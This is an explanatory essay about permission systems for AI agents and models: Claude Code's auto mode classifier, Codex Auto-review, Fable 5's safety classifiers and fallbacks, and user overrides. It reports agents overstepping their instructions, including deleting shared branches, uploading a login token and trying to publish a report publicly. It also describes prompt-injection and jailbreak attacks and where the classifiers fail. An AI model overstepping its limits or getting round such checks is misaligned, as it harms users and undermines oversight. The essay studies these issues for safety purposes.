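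Users who were tired of prompts had two alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where commands can reach only certain files and websites, but they had to configure it for each new capability the agent needed. Or they could turn off the prompts with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions", which left them with almost no protection. That matters because agents can overstep even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic logged incidents in which its own agents deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. In each case, the agent was trying to help and went further than anyone had asked.

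Anthropic built auto mode as a compromise in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks actions. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, gives the same default. Automated runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

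### How auto mode checks an action

Each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or employer has written to allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that the agent could run any code it liked.
2. Claude Code approves most file reading, and edits inside the project folder, without consulting the classifier. Programmers can usually undo such edits with git. A few sensitive files are exceptions.
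3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user again. Approving the action in that prompt restarts auto mode.

Some deletions skip the classifier. If the agent tries to delete the user's whole home folder from a terminal session, Claude Code asks the user directly and blocks the deletion if nobody responds within two minutes.

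The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's proposed commands and a file of standing instructions for the project. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't mislead the classifier. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file might contain text written to manipulate the classifier. Without those results, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked that name up or guessed it. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the commands. That version missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

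The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second reasons at greater length, but only about actions the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' real use and on invented attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
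|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These figures date from auto mode's launch, and Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model by default and given it more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

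At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to reach 20 false blocks if they were spread evenly. When a session reaches the 20-block limit sooner, it is probably because the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or the classifier keeps blocking a harmless destination it doesn't recognise.

### Mistakes about what the user agreed to

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, in effect granting an override that nobody had requested. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" a proposed set of changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

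Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that had a clear purpose but limits that were easy to overstep. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's jobs with similar names. The researchers compared each action the agent took with a list of what the request permitted.

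Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because the classifier doesn't check direct edits to project files, which the agent often made when the expected command wasn't available. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they placed permitted and forbidden targets as close together as possible. They also ran the test in the spring, and Anthropic's current rules cover some similar cases, such as commands that affect other people's jobs on a shared cluster. The exemption for ordinary edits in the project folder remains. It makes sense for source code, which git can restore, but much less for a file that controls live jobs.

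### When the user's words lift a block

Users can overrule many of the classifier's blocks just by saying what they want. Anthropic documents four kinds of rule, which the classifier applies in this order:

1. Hard deny rules block an action whatever the user says.
2. Soft deny rules block destructive or risky actions, but exceptions and the user's explicit intent can override them.
3. Exceptions allow particular actions that a soft deny rule would otherwise block.
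4. Explicit user intent lifts any remaining soft block if the user's message "directly and specifically" describes the action.

Anthropic's example is a force-push, which replaces a branch's history on a shared server with the user's own version and can erase colleagues' work. If a user asks the agent to "clean up the repo" and the agent decides to force-push, the soft deny rule stops it, because tidying a project doesn't usually involve rewriting its history. If the user says "force-push this branch", the classifier allows it.

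*Permission modes* adds that the user has to name whatever makes the action dangerous. Replying "you can force-push" after a block isn't enough, because it doesn't specify the branch. An approval also covers only one action unless the user says it should continue to apply.

This override is well designed in several ways. Only the user knows what they meant by "clean up". An honest user who wants a force-push can type the extra words in a few seconds. They have to include the relevant detail, much as retyping a suspicious publisher's name made people look at it. Someone who asks for a general clean-up can't accidentally authorise destroying a colleague's branch, provided the classifier follows its rules.

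The user's words can also make auto mode stricter. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would normally allow, and the agent can't lift that restriction by deciding that pushing is now acceptable. But the classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A written deny rule is safer for anything important.

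A user can name an action without understanding it. A beginner might copy "force-push this branch" from a forum without knowing what it does. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, suggests that the user's message carries a lot of weight. The researchers first put instructions to propose certain actions in the agent's system prompt, which holds background instructions separate from the user's messages, and auto mode blocked some of those actions. When they put the same instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action they presented. A criminal who persuades somebody to type the right sentence could therefore get past many of the blocks.

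### Why sending data out is different

Anthropic's built-in hard deny rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending private code, passwords or other sensitive information outside the user's trusted systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company where an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped the agent and asked the user what to do.

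Exfiltration deserves stricter treatment than a force-push. A colleague may have a copy of an overwritten branch, but nobody can take back a password once a stranger has it. The leaked information often belongs to customers or an employer, so the user isn't entitled to accept the risk for everyone affected. And a user who says "send them the report" may not know that the agent has included a file of passwords.

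A hard deny is usually a soft block, because the user can leave auto mode and approve the command at an ordinary prompt, or run it without the agent. Users can even remove the built-in exfiltration rule by replacing the hard deny list in their own settings. But they can't lift the block with a message in the conversation, which sends them to a prompt where they at least have a chance to see the exact command.

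An employer's administrator can forbid a command in centrally managed settings, and Claude Code then refuses it in every mode. Administrators shouldn't rely on soft deny rules for this, because a developer can add an exception that overrides them.

Administrators can also fix false positives. By default the classifier treats only the project folder and the servers already connected to it as trusted, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. An administrator can list the company's storage, websites and code servers as trusted, so that employees don't each have to supply this information repeatedly. Listing a storage service as trusted lets the agent send data there, but doesn't authorise it to delete what is already there. Similarly, making a repository private doesn't authorise the agent to put passwords in it.

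Claude Code ignores such trust settings when they come from files inside the project. Otherwise, a programmer could download a malicious project whose settings made Claude Code trust its author's server.

### How Codex handles an override

OpenAI's Codex starts from a stricter boundary. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent normally works in a sandbox with no network access and can usually change only the current project. It has to ask for approval to go beyond these limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends those requests to a second AI agent instead of the user.

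| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, agent's commands, project instructions | User's messages, agent's commands and visible comments, relevant command results |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
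| Overruling one block | Name the action and its danger, or pick it from a list of blocked actions | Pick it from a list with the /approve command |

A Codex user who disagrees with a block can type /approve and choose from up to ten recent denials. The approval covers one retry of that exact action. If the reviewer blocked an upload of test results to a partner's server, for example, approving it wouldn't permit uploading a second file there or the same file elsewhere. Codex also sends the retry through the reviewer again, with a note that the user has approved it. The reviewer can still block the retry if its policy doesn't let users overrule that type of block.

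/approve gives the reviewer new information, but the reviewer can still refuse the action. This is useful if the user has misunderstood the risk or a criminal has deceived them. But a user who has already examined the action and has a good reason for it may find a second refusal maddening, and may turn the reviewer off.

Users can also authorise an action in advance, as in Claude Code. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer may approve high-risk actions if the user has given sufficient authorisation.

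*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely OpenAI's own employees need to step in. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

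The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in tests with invented cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's results, because the two companies used different cases. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

### Commands that hide what they do

Approving the exact command isn't always enough, because a command may do something that its text doesn't reveal. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for "make migrate" to be run to carry out a database migration, an update to how the database is organised. The command runs steps stored in a project file, and in their test those steps also deleted three tables of data. The user had explicitly asked for the command but had never agreed to lose the tables.

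The researchers built 102 tasks with hidden damage of this kind, each with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. They ran auto mode with an agent and a classifier model from other companies, so the results don't measure Anthropic's current product exactly. With auto mode, 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 72% when nothing checked the commands.

Their alternative runs each command in a sandbox first and reports what changed to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer objects, the system restores the earlier state. With this method, 8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the system blocked 1% of the matching harmless tasks. Without the report of what changed, the same reviewer blocked 62% of the harmless tasks.

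A report like this could also improve human overrides. A programmer can judge the warning "This command will delete three tables" more easily than the bare command "make migrate". The method has limits. A sandbox can't undo a message that has already left the computer, so Wu and colleagues disabled network access. Malicious software might also behave well until the test is over, a possibility they didn't examine.

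Hidden danger can also come from text the agent reads. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page or file, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. The user never agreed to those instructions, so an override based on explicit intent shouldn't apply. Auto mode scans incoming text for such instructions, warns the agent about them, and separately checks whether the agent's next action matches what the user asked for.

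Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test this. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the checks switched off, so the models account for most of the resistance to attacks. About 5.8% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Codex's Auto-review, though OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly afterwards.

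*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack that the researcher Rehberger published on 26 August, which worked in three of five runs against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a score of zero out of 720 didn't mean the system was secure. Rehberger was told that the real protection comes from isolating the agent and controlling its network access.

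### Testing people against the classifier

Anthropic's main argument for making auto mode the default is that people are worse than the classifier at checking an agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

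The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, and neither stopped the remaining 110, about one in ten.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. Habituation is a likely explanation, as with the students who saw the same app warning every day.

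The study probably exaggerates how careless programmers are with their own work. The testers were paid to finish a task in a test environment, where a deleted folder would have hurt nobody they knew. Early browser experiments had the same problem. Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

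Real sessions showed a gap in the same direction as the experiment, but a smaller one. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

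The study has a bigger limitation for decisions about overrides. The testers were answering one of many similar routine prompts, and nobody had told them that a classifier considered this command dangerous. A user who sees one block a week, with a reason attached, is in a very different position. The experiment supports giving routine checks to a classifier, but it can't show how well people would judge the few actions it stops.

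It also doesn't measure false positives, because Anthropic reported only how often testers approved dangerous commands. Real users approve 97% of all prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. That is only about 1.1 times the 86.4% rate at which testers approved dangerous commands. If people overrode blocks as indiscriminately, overrides would do more harm than good whenever the damage from a dangerous command was much worse than the harm from a wrong block. But the two figures come from different groups, and neither involves a block. A better experiment would show testers a mixture of correct and mistaken blocks, with the reason for each, and count how many of each kind they overrode.

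Anthropic has some evidence that people pay attention when the question is worth asking. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. A plan is in ordinary language and usually appears before the user has handed over the task. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous, and the "no" option invites them to say what to change. Still, a programmer who would approve an obscure deletion command without reading it might well object to a plan that says "delete the old customer records".

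### Switching the protection off

Many users had already loosened the checks themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all the checks.

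OpenAI saw the same behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's restrictions, and that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command starting with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the protections off.

These choices override every future warning, including warnings about dangers the user hasn't imagined. A user who allows all Python programs because they are tired of approving a harmless test also allows a Python program that deletes their files. While auto mode is active, it suspends the broadest rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a particular test. OpenAI advises Codex users to write similarly narrow rules.

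OpenAI has also made its settings more explicit. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reports that in August the company removed the "full auto" option, which set both what the agent could access and when it had to ask for approval. Users now choose these separately, and can turn on Auto-review for a session with a single option.

Claude Code still offers bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated computers that the agent can't damage. The user has to enable it when starting the program and accept a warning the first time. Even then, Claude Code keeps a few protections, such as a prompt before it deletes the home folder. A user can remove that prompt too, with a setting whose name includes "even more dangerously skip permissions". Employers can disable bypass mode.

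A stricter classifier can prevent less harm if it leads users to switch it off. Suppose one version catches 89% of dangerous actions and no users switch it off. A stricter version catches 95%, but its false positives lead a tenth of users to switch to bypass mode. If those users face the same risks as everyone else, the stricter version stops only 85.5% of dangerous actions overall. Letting users override the classifier for a single action can help prevent this, because they can run a wrongly blocked command and stay protected on all the others.

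## Blocks that no ordinary user can lift

Programmers can switch off nearly all of a coding agent's checks, and the files at risk are often their own. But when a request could help somebody build a weapon or break into other people's computers, AI companies impose a hard block that the user can't lift by clicking a button or explaining what the answer is for.

### When a hard block makes sense

A hard block is easiest to defend when the possible harm is severe and falls on people who never agreed to the risk. In the worked example where one harmful request did as much damage as 10,000 wrong blocks, an override did more good than harm only if fewer than about 1 in 6,300 malicious users completed the override, and no button keeps them out that reliably.

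The case is even stronger when the wording of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, which is common in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the same germ that the vaccine protects against. Somebody who wanted to hurt people might ask the same questions as these researchers, and a classifier that saw only the text couldn't tell them apart.

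Some of the people asking may also be skilled and patient. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Requiring them to give a reason wouldn't stop them. A company also can't rely on its newest model to detect a false story. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the older Opus 5 did.

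Many requests meet only some of these conditions. Suppose a company asks for a fake bank email to test whether its employees would fall for it. The request is ambiguous and its purpose is hard to check, but criminals can write such an email without AI, so a hard block would mostly stop the people running the test. The decision to block should depend mainly on "uplift", Anthropic's term for how much the model adds to the help an attacker could get elsewhere.

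A hard block can also lead to deaths by slowing medical research. The calculation sets the loss from a wrong block at 1, but the loss might be 100 for a scientist working on a new drug. Then harmless users would have to override at least 19 times as often as malicious ones, instead of 1,902 times. A plain button would still fall short of that ratio because both groups would press it at similar rates, but checking the scientist's identity might achieve it.

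### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted organisations, and Fable 5, which had stricter safety classifiers, went to everyone. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, only requests that look very clearly safe pass. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier much larger than in any earlier launch, so that fewer harmful requests would get through.

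The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Suppose requests that would really help an attacker score above 0.6, and the company sets the threshold at 0.3. An attacker finds a way of wording requests that lowers every score by 0.2. A request that scored 0.45 now scores 0.25 and gets an answer, but it was probably harmless anyway. A dangerous request that scored 0.7 now scores 0.5, and the classifier still blocks it. To defeat the whole system, the attacker needs a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks an entire class of harmful answers.

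Anthropic says outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours before launch looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. The block is therefore very hard to break, though Anthropic doubts that any model can resist every jailbreak.

Anthropic's broadest block covered biology. For earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It stopped trusting that approach partly because its models had become much better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

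Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such work from everyday biology. It chose to launch with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That is a good defence of a temporary block, since people with biology questions could still use Opus 4.8, the best model most of them had before the launch, and everyone else got a better model sooner. But the defence weakens the longer the block lasts, and it offers little to somebody who paid for Fable and wanted help understanding a blood test.

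### A weaker answer instead of none

When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead. This fallback reduces the loss from a wrong block. If Opus's answer is four fifths as useful as Fable's would have been, the user loses a fifth of the value instead of all of it.

A milder consequence for each user also gives the company a reason to flag more requests. Under the rule in the calculation, with H at 10,000, the classifier should block anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. If the harm of a wrong block is only 0.2, that threshold falls to about 0.002%.

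Falling back to a weaker model protects the public only if that model gives attackers little they couldn't already get. Anthropic now chooses the weaker model by subject. Biology questions go to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable than Fable at long research tasks that could lead to serious risks. Offensive cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 is too capable in that area to answer them freely. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

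*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, points out that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model, Opus 4.8. An attacker gains little by jailbreaking Opus 4.8 through Fable rather than directly, but this means part of Fable's safety depends on an older model.

Honest users can mistake frequent fallbacks for a worse model. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, many users thought Anthropic had made it less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company found that the model hadn't changed, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 percentage points below the otherwise identical Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to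 do with cybersecurity.

### How often Fable fell back

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain one question or several hundred, so this figure doesn't show what share of requests the classifiers flagged. It also can't be compared with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's earlier weapons classifier flagged, because the units differ.

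The average fallback rate across all users is a poor measure of how often specialists are affected. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and every one of those fell back, they would add only two percentage points to the overall rate. Rob T. Lee, the research chief of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO, a security magazine, that Fable 5 automatically rerouted his routine defensive work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics. Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's product heads, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew some harmless requests would be blocked at first and was working to improve the safeguards after launch.

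### The cyber classifier gets stricter

The first major revision made the false positives worse. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic said the researchers had got into the safety margin and reached only routine defensive work.

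Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It admitted that this classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If Anthropic's account is right, programmers got more false positives in exchange for blocking something attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its account. The stricter classifier may still have been worth it, since the alternative was a suspension that stopped every request, harmless or harmful. But this was a poor way to set a threshold, because the margin widened in response to an alarm, before anyone had agreed on how serious the bypass was.

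Anthropic then proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The criteria would be how much a technique adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would give a company better grounds for leaving a classifier unchanged when someone gets past it but obtains only a harmless answer.

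### The biology classifier gets more precise

In early August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The company rewrote the rules for what to block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

That figure also shows how broad the original block was. If the tests reflected ordinary use, about 85% of biology fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic let Fable answer two months later. Fable could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks.

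Fallbacks can become less frequent because a classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or because the company has made it less strict. Anthropic says it improved the classifier and verified that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. It did not publish a rate of missed harmful requests with the announcement, so the 85% figure measures only the benefit to users.

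Professional biologists gained much less. Fable continued to send questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic advised against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. A more precise classifier isn't enough for these biologists, because Anthropic wants to block the questions their work requires.

### Later versions

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. Anthropic still expected significantly fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, partly because it had changed what the classifier should block.

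| Subject | Fable 5.1 answers | A weaker model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, finding flaws in source code | Building exploits or malware, finding flaws in compiled programs |
| Biology | Laboratory results, symptoms, education | Much of virology, toxicology, drug and molecular design |
| AI development | Nearly all ordinary coding | A narrow set of tasks, such as infrastructure for training frontier models |

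Defenders usually have their own software's source code, the text that programmers write, while attackers often have only the compiled program that a computer runs. Anthropic therefore uses the type of file as a clue to who is asking. File type is harder to fake than a claimed profession, but it counts against honest users who have a harmless reason to look for flaws in a compiled program. It also fails for open-source software, because anyone can download the source code.

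Press accounts of the improvement differ. MacRumors (2026) reported that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. These are different measures, because interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives. Both figures apply to some users rather than all. Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

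Customers seem to have pushed Anthropic towards these changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the release as partly a response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions. So a company can have a commercial reason to reduce false positives, at least when it blocks paying developers who can easily switch to a competitor.

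Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, cybersecurity must have made up roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's total. If the biology reductions compound, about 9 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch would still happen.

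Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits and most biology research tasks. On at least one test of scientific work, the safeguards now lower Fable's score only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

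### Answers weakened without notice

All the fallbacks described so far come with a notice. At launch, Anthropic planned a different safeguard against people using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models, and it would have been invisible.

Willison (2026) drew attention to the plan a day after the launch in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, which quoted a passage from the 319-page system card. In it, Anthropic wrote that recent models could speed up their own development, so it would limit Fable's effectiveness for work such as designing specialised AI chips or the systems that train large models. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models.

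Fable would give a worse answer to these requests rather than refuse them or pass them to another model. The system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed several possible ways to do this, including changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

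Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He also found the justification, which rests on AI systems rapidly improving themselves, "pretty science-fiction". Many researchers were angry too. Within two days, Anthropic reversed the policy and said flagged requests would instead visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the company needs time to make it robust. Anthropic says it can aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly because attackers don't know when they have triggered it.

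Users can't contest an intervention they don't know about. An engineer who sees a notice can rephrase the request, use another product or report the mistake, but one who unknowingly gets bad advice may spend a week building on it, then blame the model or their own work. Anthropic would also lose reports that help it find false positives, so its claim of having very few would be hard to check.

Secretly weakening some answers also harms users whose answers are unaffected. Once users know that a company sometimes does this, anyone who gets a poor answer on a related subject has to wonder whether it was deliberate. Describing the safeguard in the system card didn't solve this, because users still weren't told when it acted. Complaints about ChatGPT's router had a similar cause.

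Even for weapons questions, where hiding a block is most tempting, a plain refusal is safer than a subtly wrong answer. The wrong answer might waste an attacker's time, but a false positive could give it to a legitimate scientist, and bad instructions for handling a dangerous germ could kill someone.

The reversal didn't settle whether Anthropic should restrict AI development at all. Willison wanted it to drop the category. Faster AI progress might be dangerous to the public, but this restriction also hinders Anthropic's competitors, so outsiders have more reason to be suspicious of it than of a block on biological weapons. The category remained in Fable 5.1, with visible fallbacks.

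### What a blocked user can still do

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the options left to users. As with Opus 5.5, users see a notice and a labelled answer when another model takes over, or they can have the conversation pause instead. After an automatic switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the flagged request is still in the conversation, so editing that message first often helps.

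The automatic switch suits someone who wants a quick answer. Pausing is better for a researcher comparing results, since a change of model halfway through could spoil the comparison.

If a file or web page triggered the classifier, removing that file or page may solve the problem. Users can also report a wrong block through "Send feedback". Anthropic uses these reports to narrow its safeguards, but describes no process for getting Fable to answer the blocked request. Anthropic does accept appeals against account bans, though most fail.

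Anthropic could afford to review appeals against single blocks if few people appealed. Suppose Fable handles a million sessions a day, 4% fall back and 1% of those users appeal. Reviewing the 400 appeals at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours a day, or eight or nine full-time reviewers. At launch Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, so the reviewers would have the conversations to read.

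They could quickly correct a mistake like the one about git hooks, where anyone who understands the subject can see that the question is harmless. They couldn't do much for a virologist whose question really is dual-use, because rereading the conversation wouldn't reveal who the virologist is. The virologist needs verified access instead.

### The right to complain under EU law

Users of online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces have a stronger right to complain under Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which exempts small companies. They have at least six months to complain electronically, free of charge, if a platform removes their post, makes it less visible, cuts off their income from it or suspends their account because of illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms.

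The platform must handle the complaint promptly and without discrimination, and reverse the decision without undue delay if the complaint gives good enough reasons. It must explain the outcome and tell the user about other options, such as an independent body that settles disputes outside court. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which can't be fully automated.

The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A chatbot's private conversations aren't spread to the public, and when Fable refuses to answer a question, it removes nothing the user has published. Article 20 therefore gives a blocked Fable user little to rely on.

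AI companies could still borrow parts of it. A reasoned reply from a person would help somebody whose legitimate work keeps triggering the classifier. The six-month period matters less, because people can still read a restored post months later, while an answer about a patient's sedation is useless by then.

### Filters that a business can adjust

Businesses that build on Google's Gemini models can loosen or turn off the filters for all but the most severe harms. A business that uses Fable 5 can choose what happens after a block, but it can't loosen the cybersecurity or biology classifiers through an ordinary setting.

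Google's approach makes good use of what a business knows about its customers. The maker of a writing tool for crime novelists can allow violent scenes, while the maker of a homework helper for children can block them. Google couldn't choose one setting that suited both. Users still can't lift a block themselves, but the business that can has a commercial reason to listen to their complaints.

Letting developers adjust filters works much less well for weapons or serious cyberattacks. A public app's developer usually knows no more than Google about an anonymous user. A malicious person can also sign up as a developer and adjust the filter themselves, so for them it is only a soft block. Google can accept that risk when the likely result is an offensive story, but not when it could be a working weapon.

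## Verified users and looser limits

Verified access lets users earn an override in advance. The user supplies evidence that the classifier can't see, such as a passport, a business registration or a security certificate, and the company loosens the limits for the account instead of for one request. A virologist can't prove anything by rewording a dual-use question, but they can show the company who they are before they ask it. In one approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told an applicant that it had "adjusted the safeguards applied to your account(s)" to allow the uses they described.

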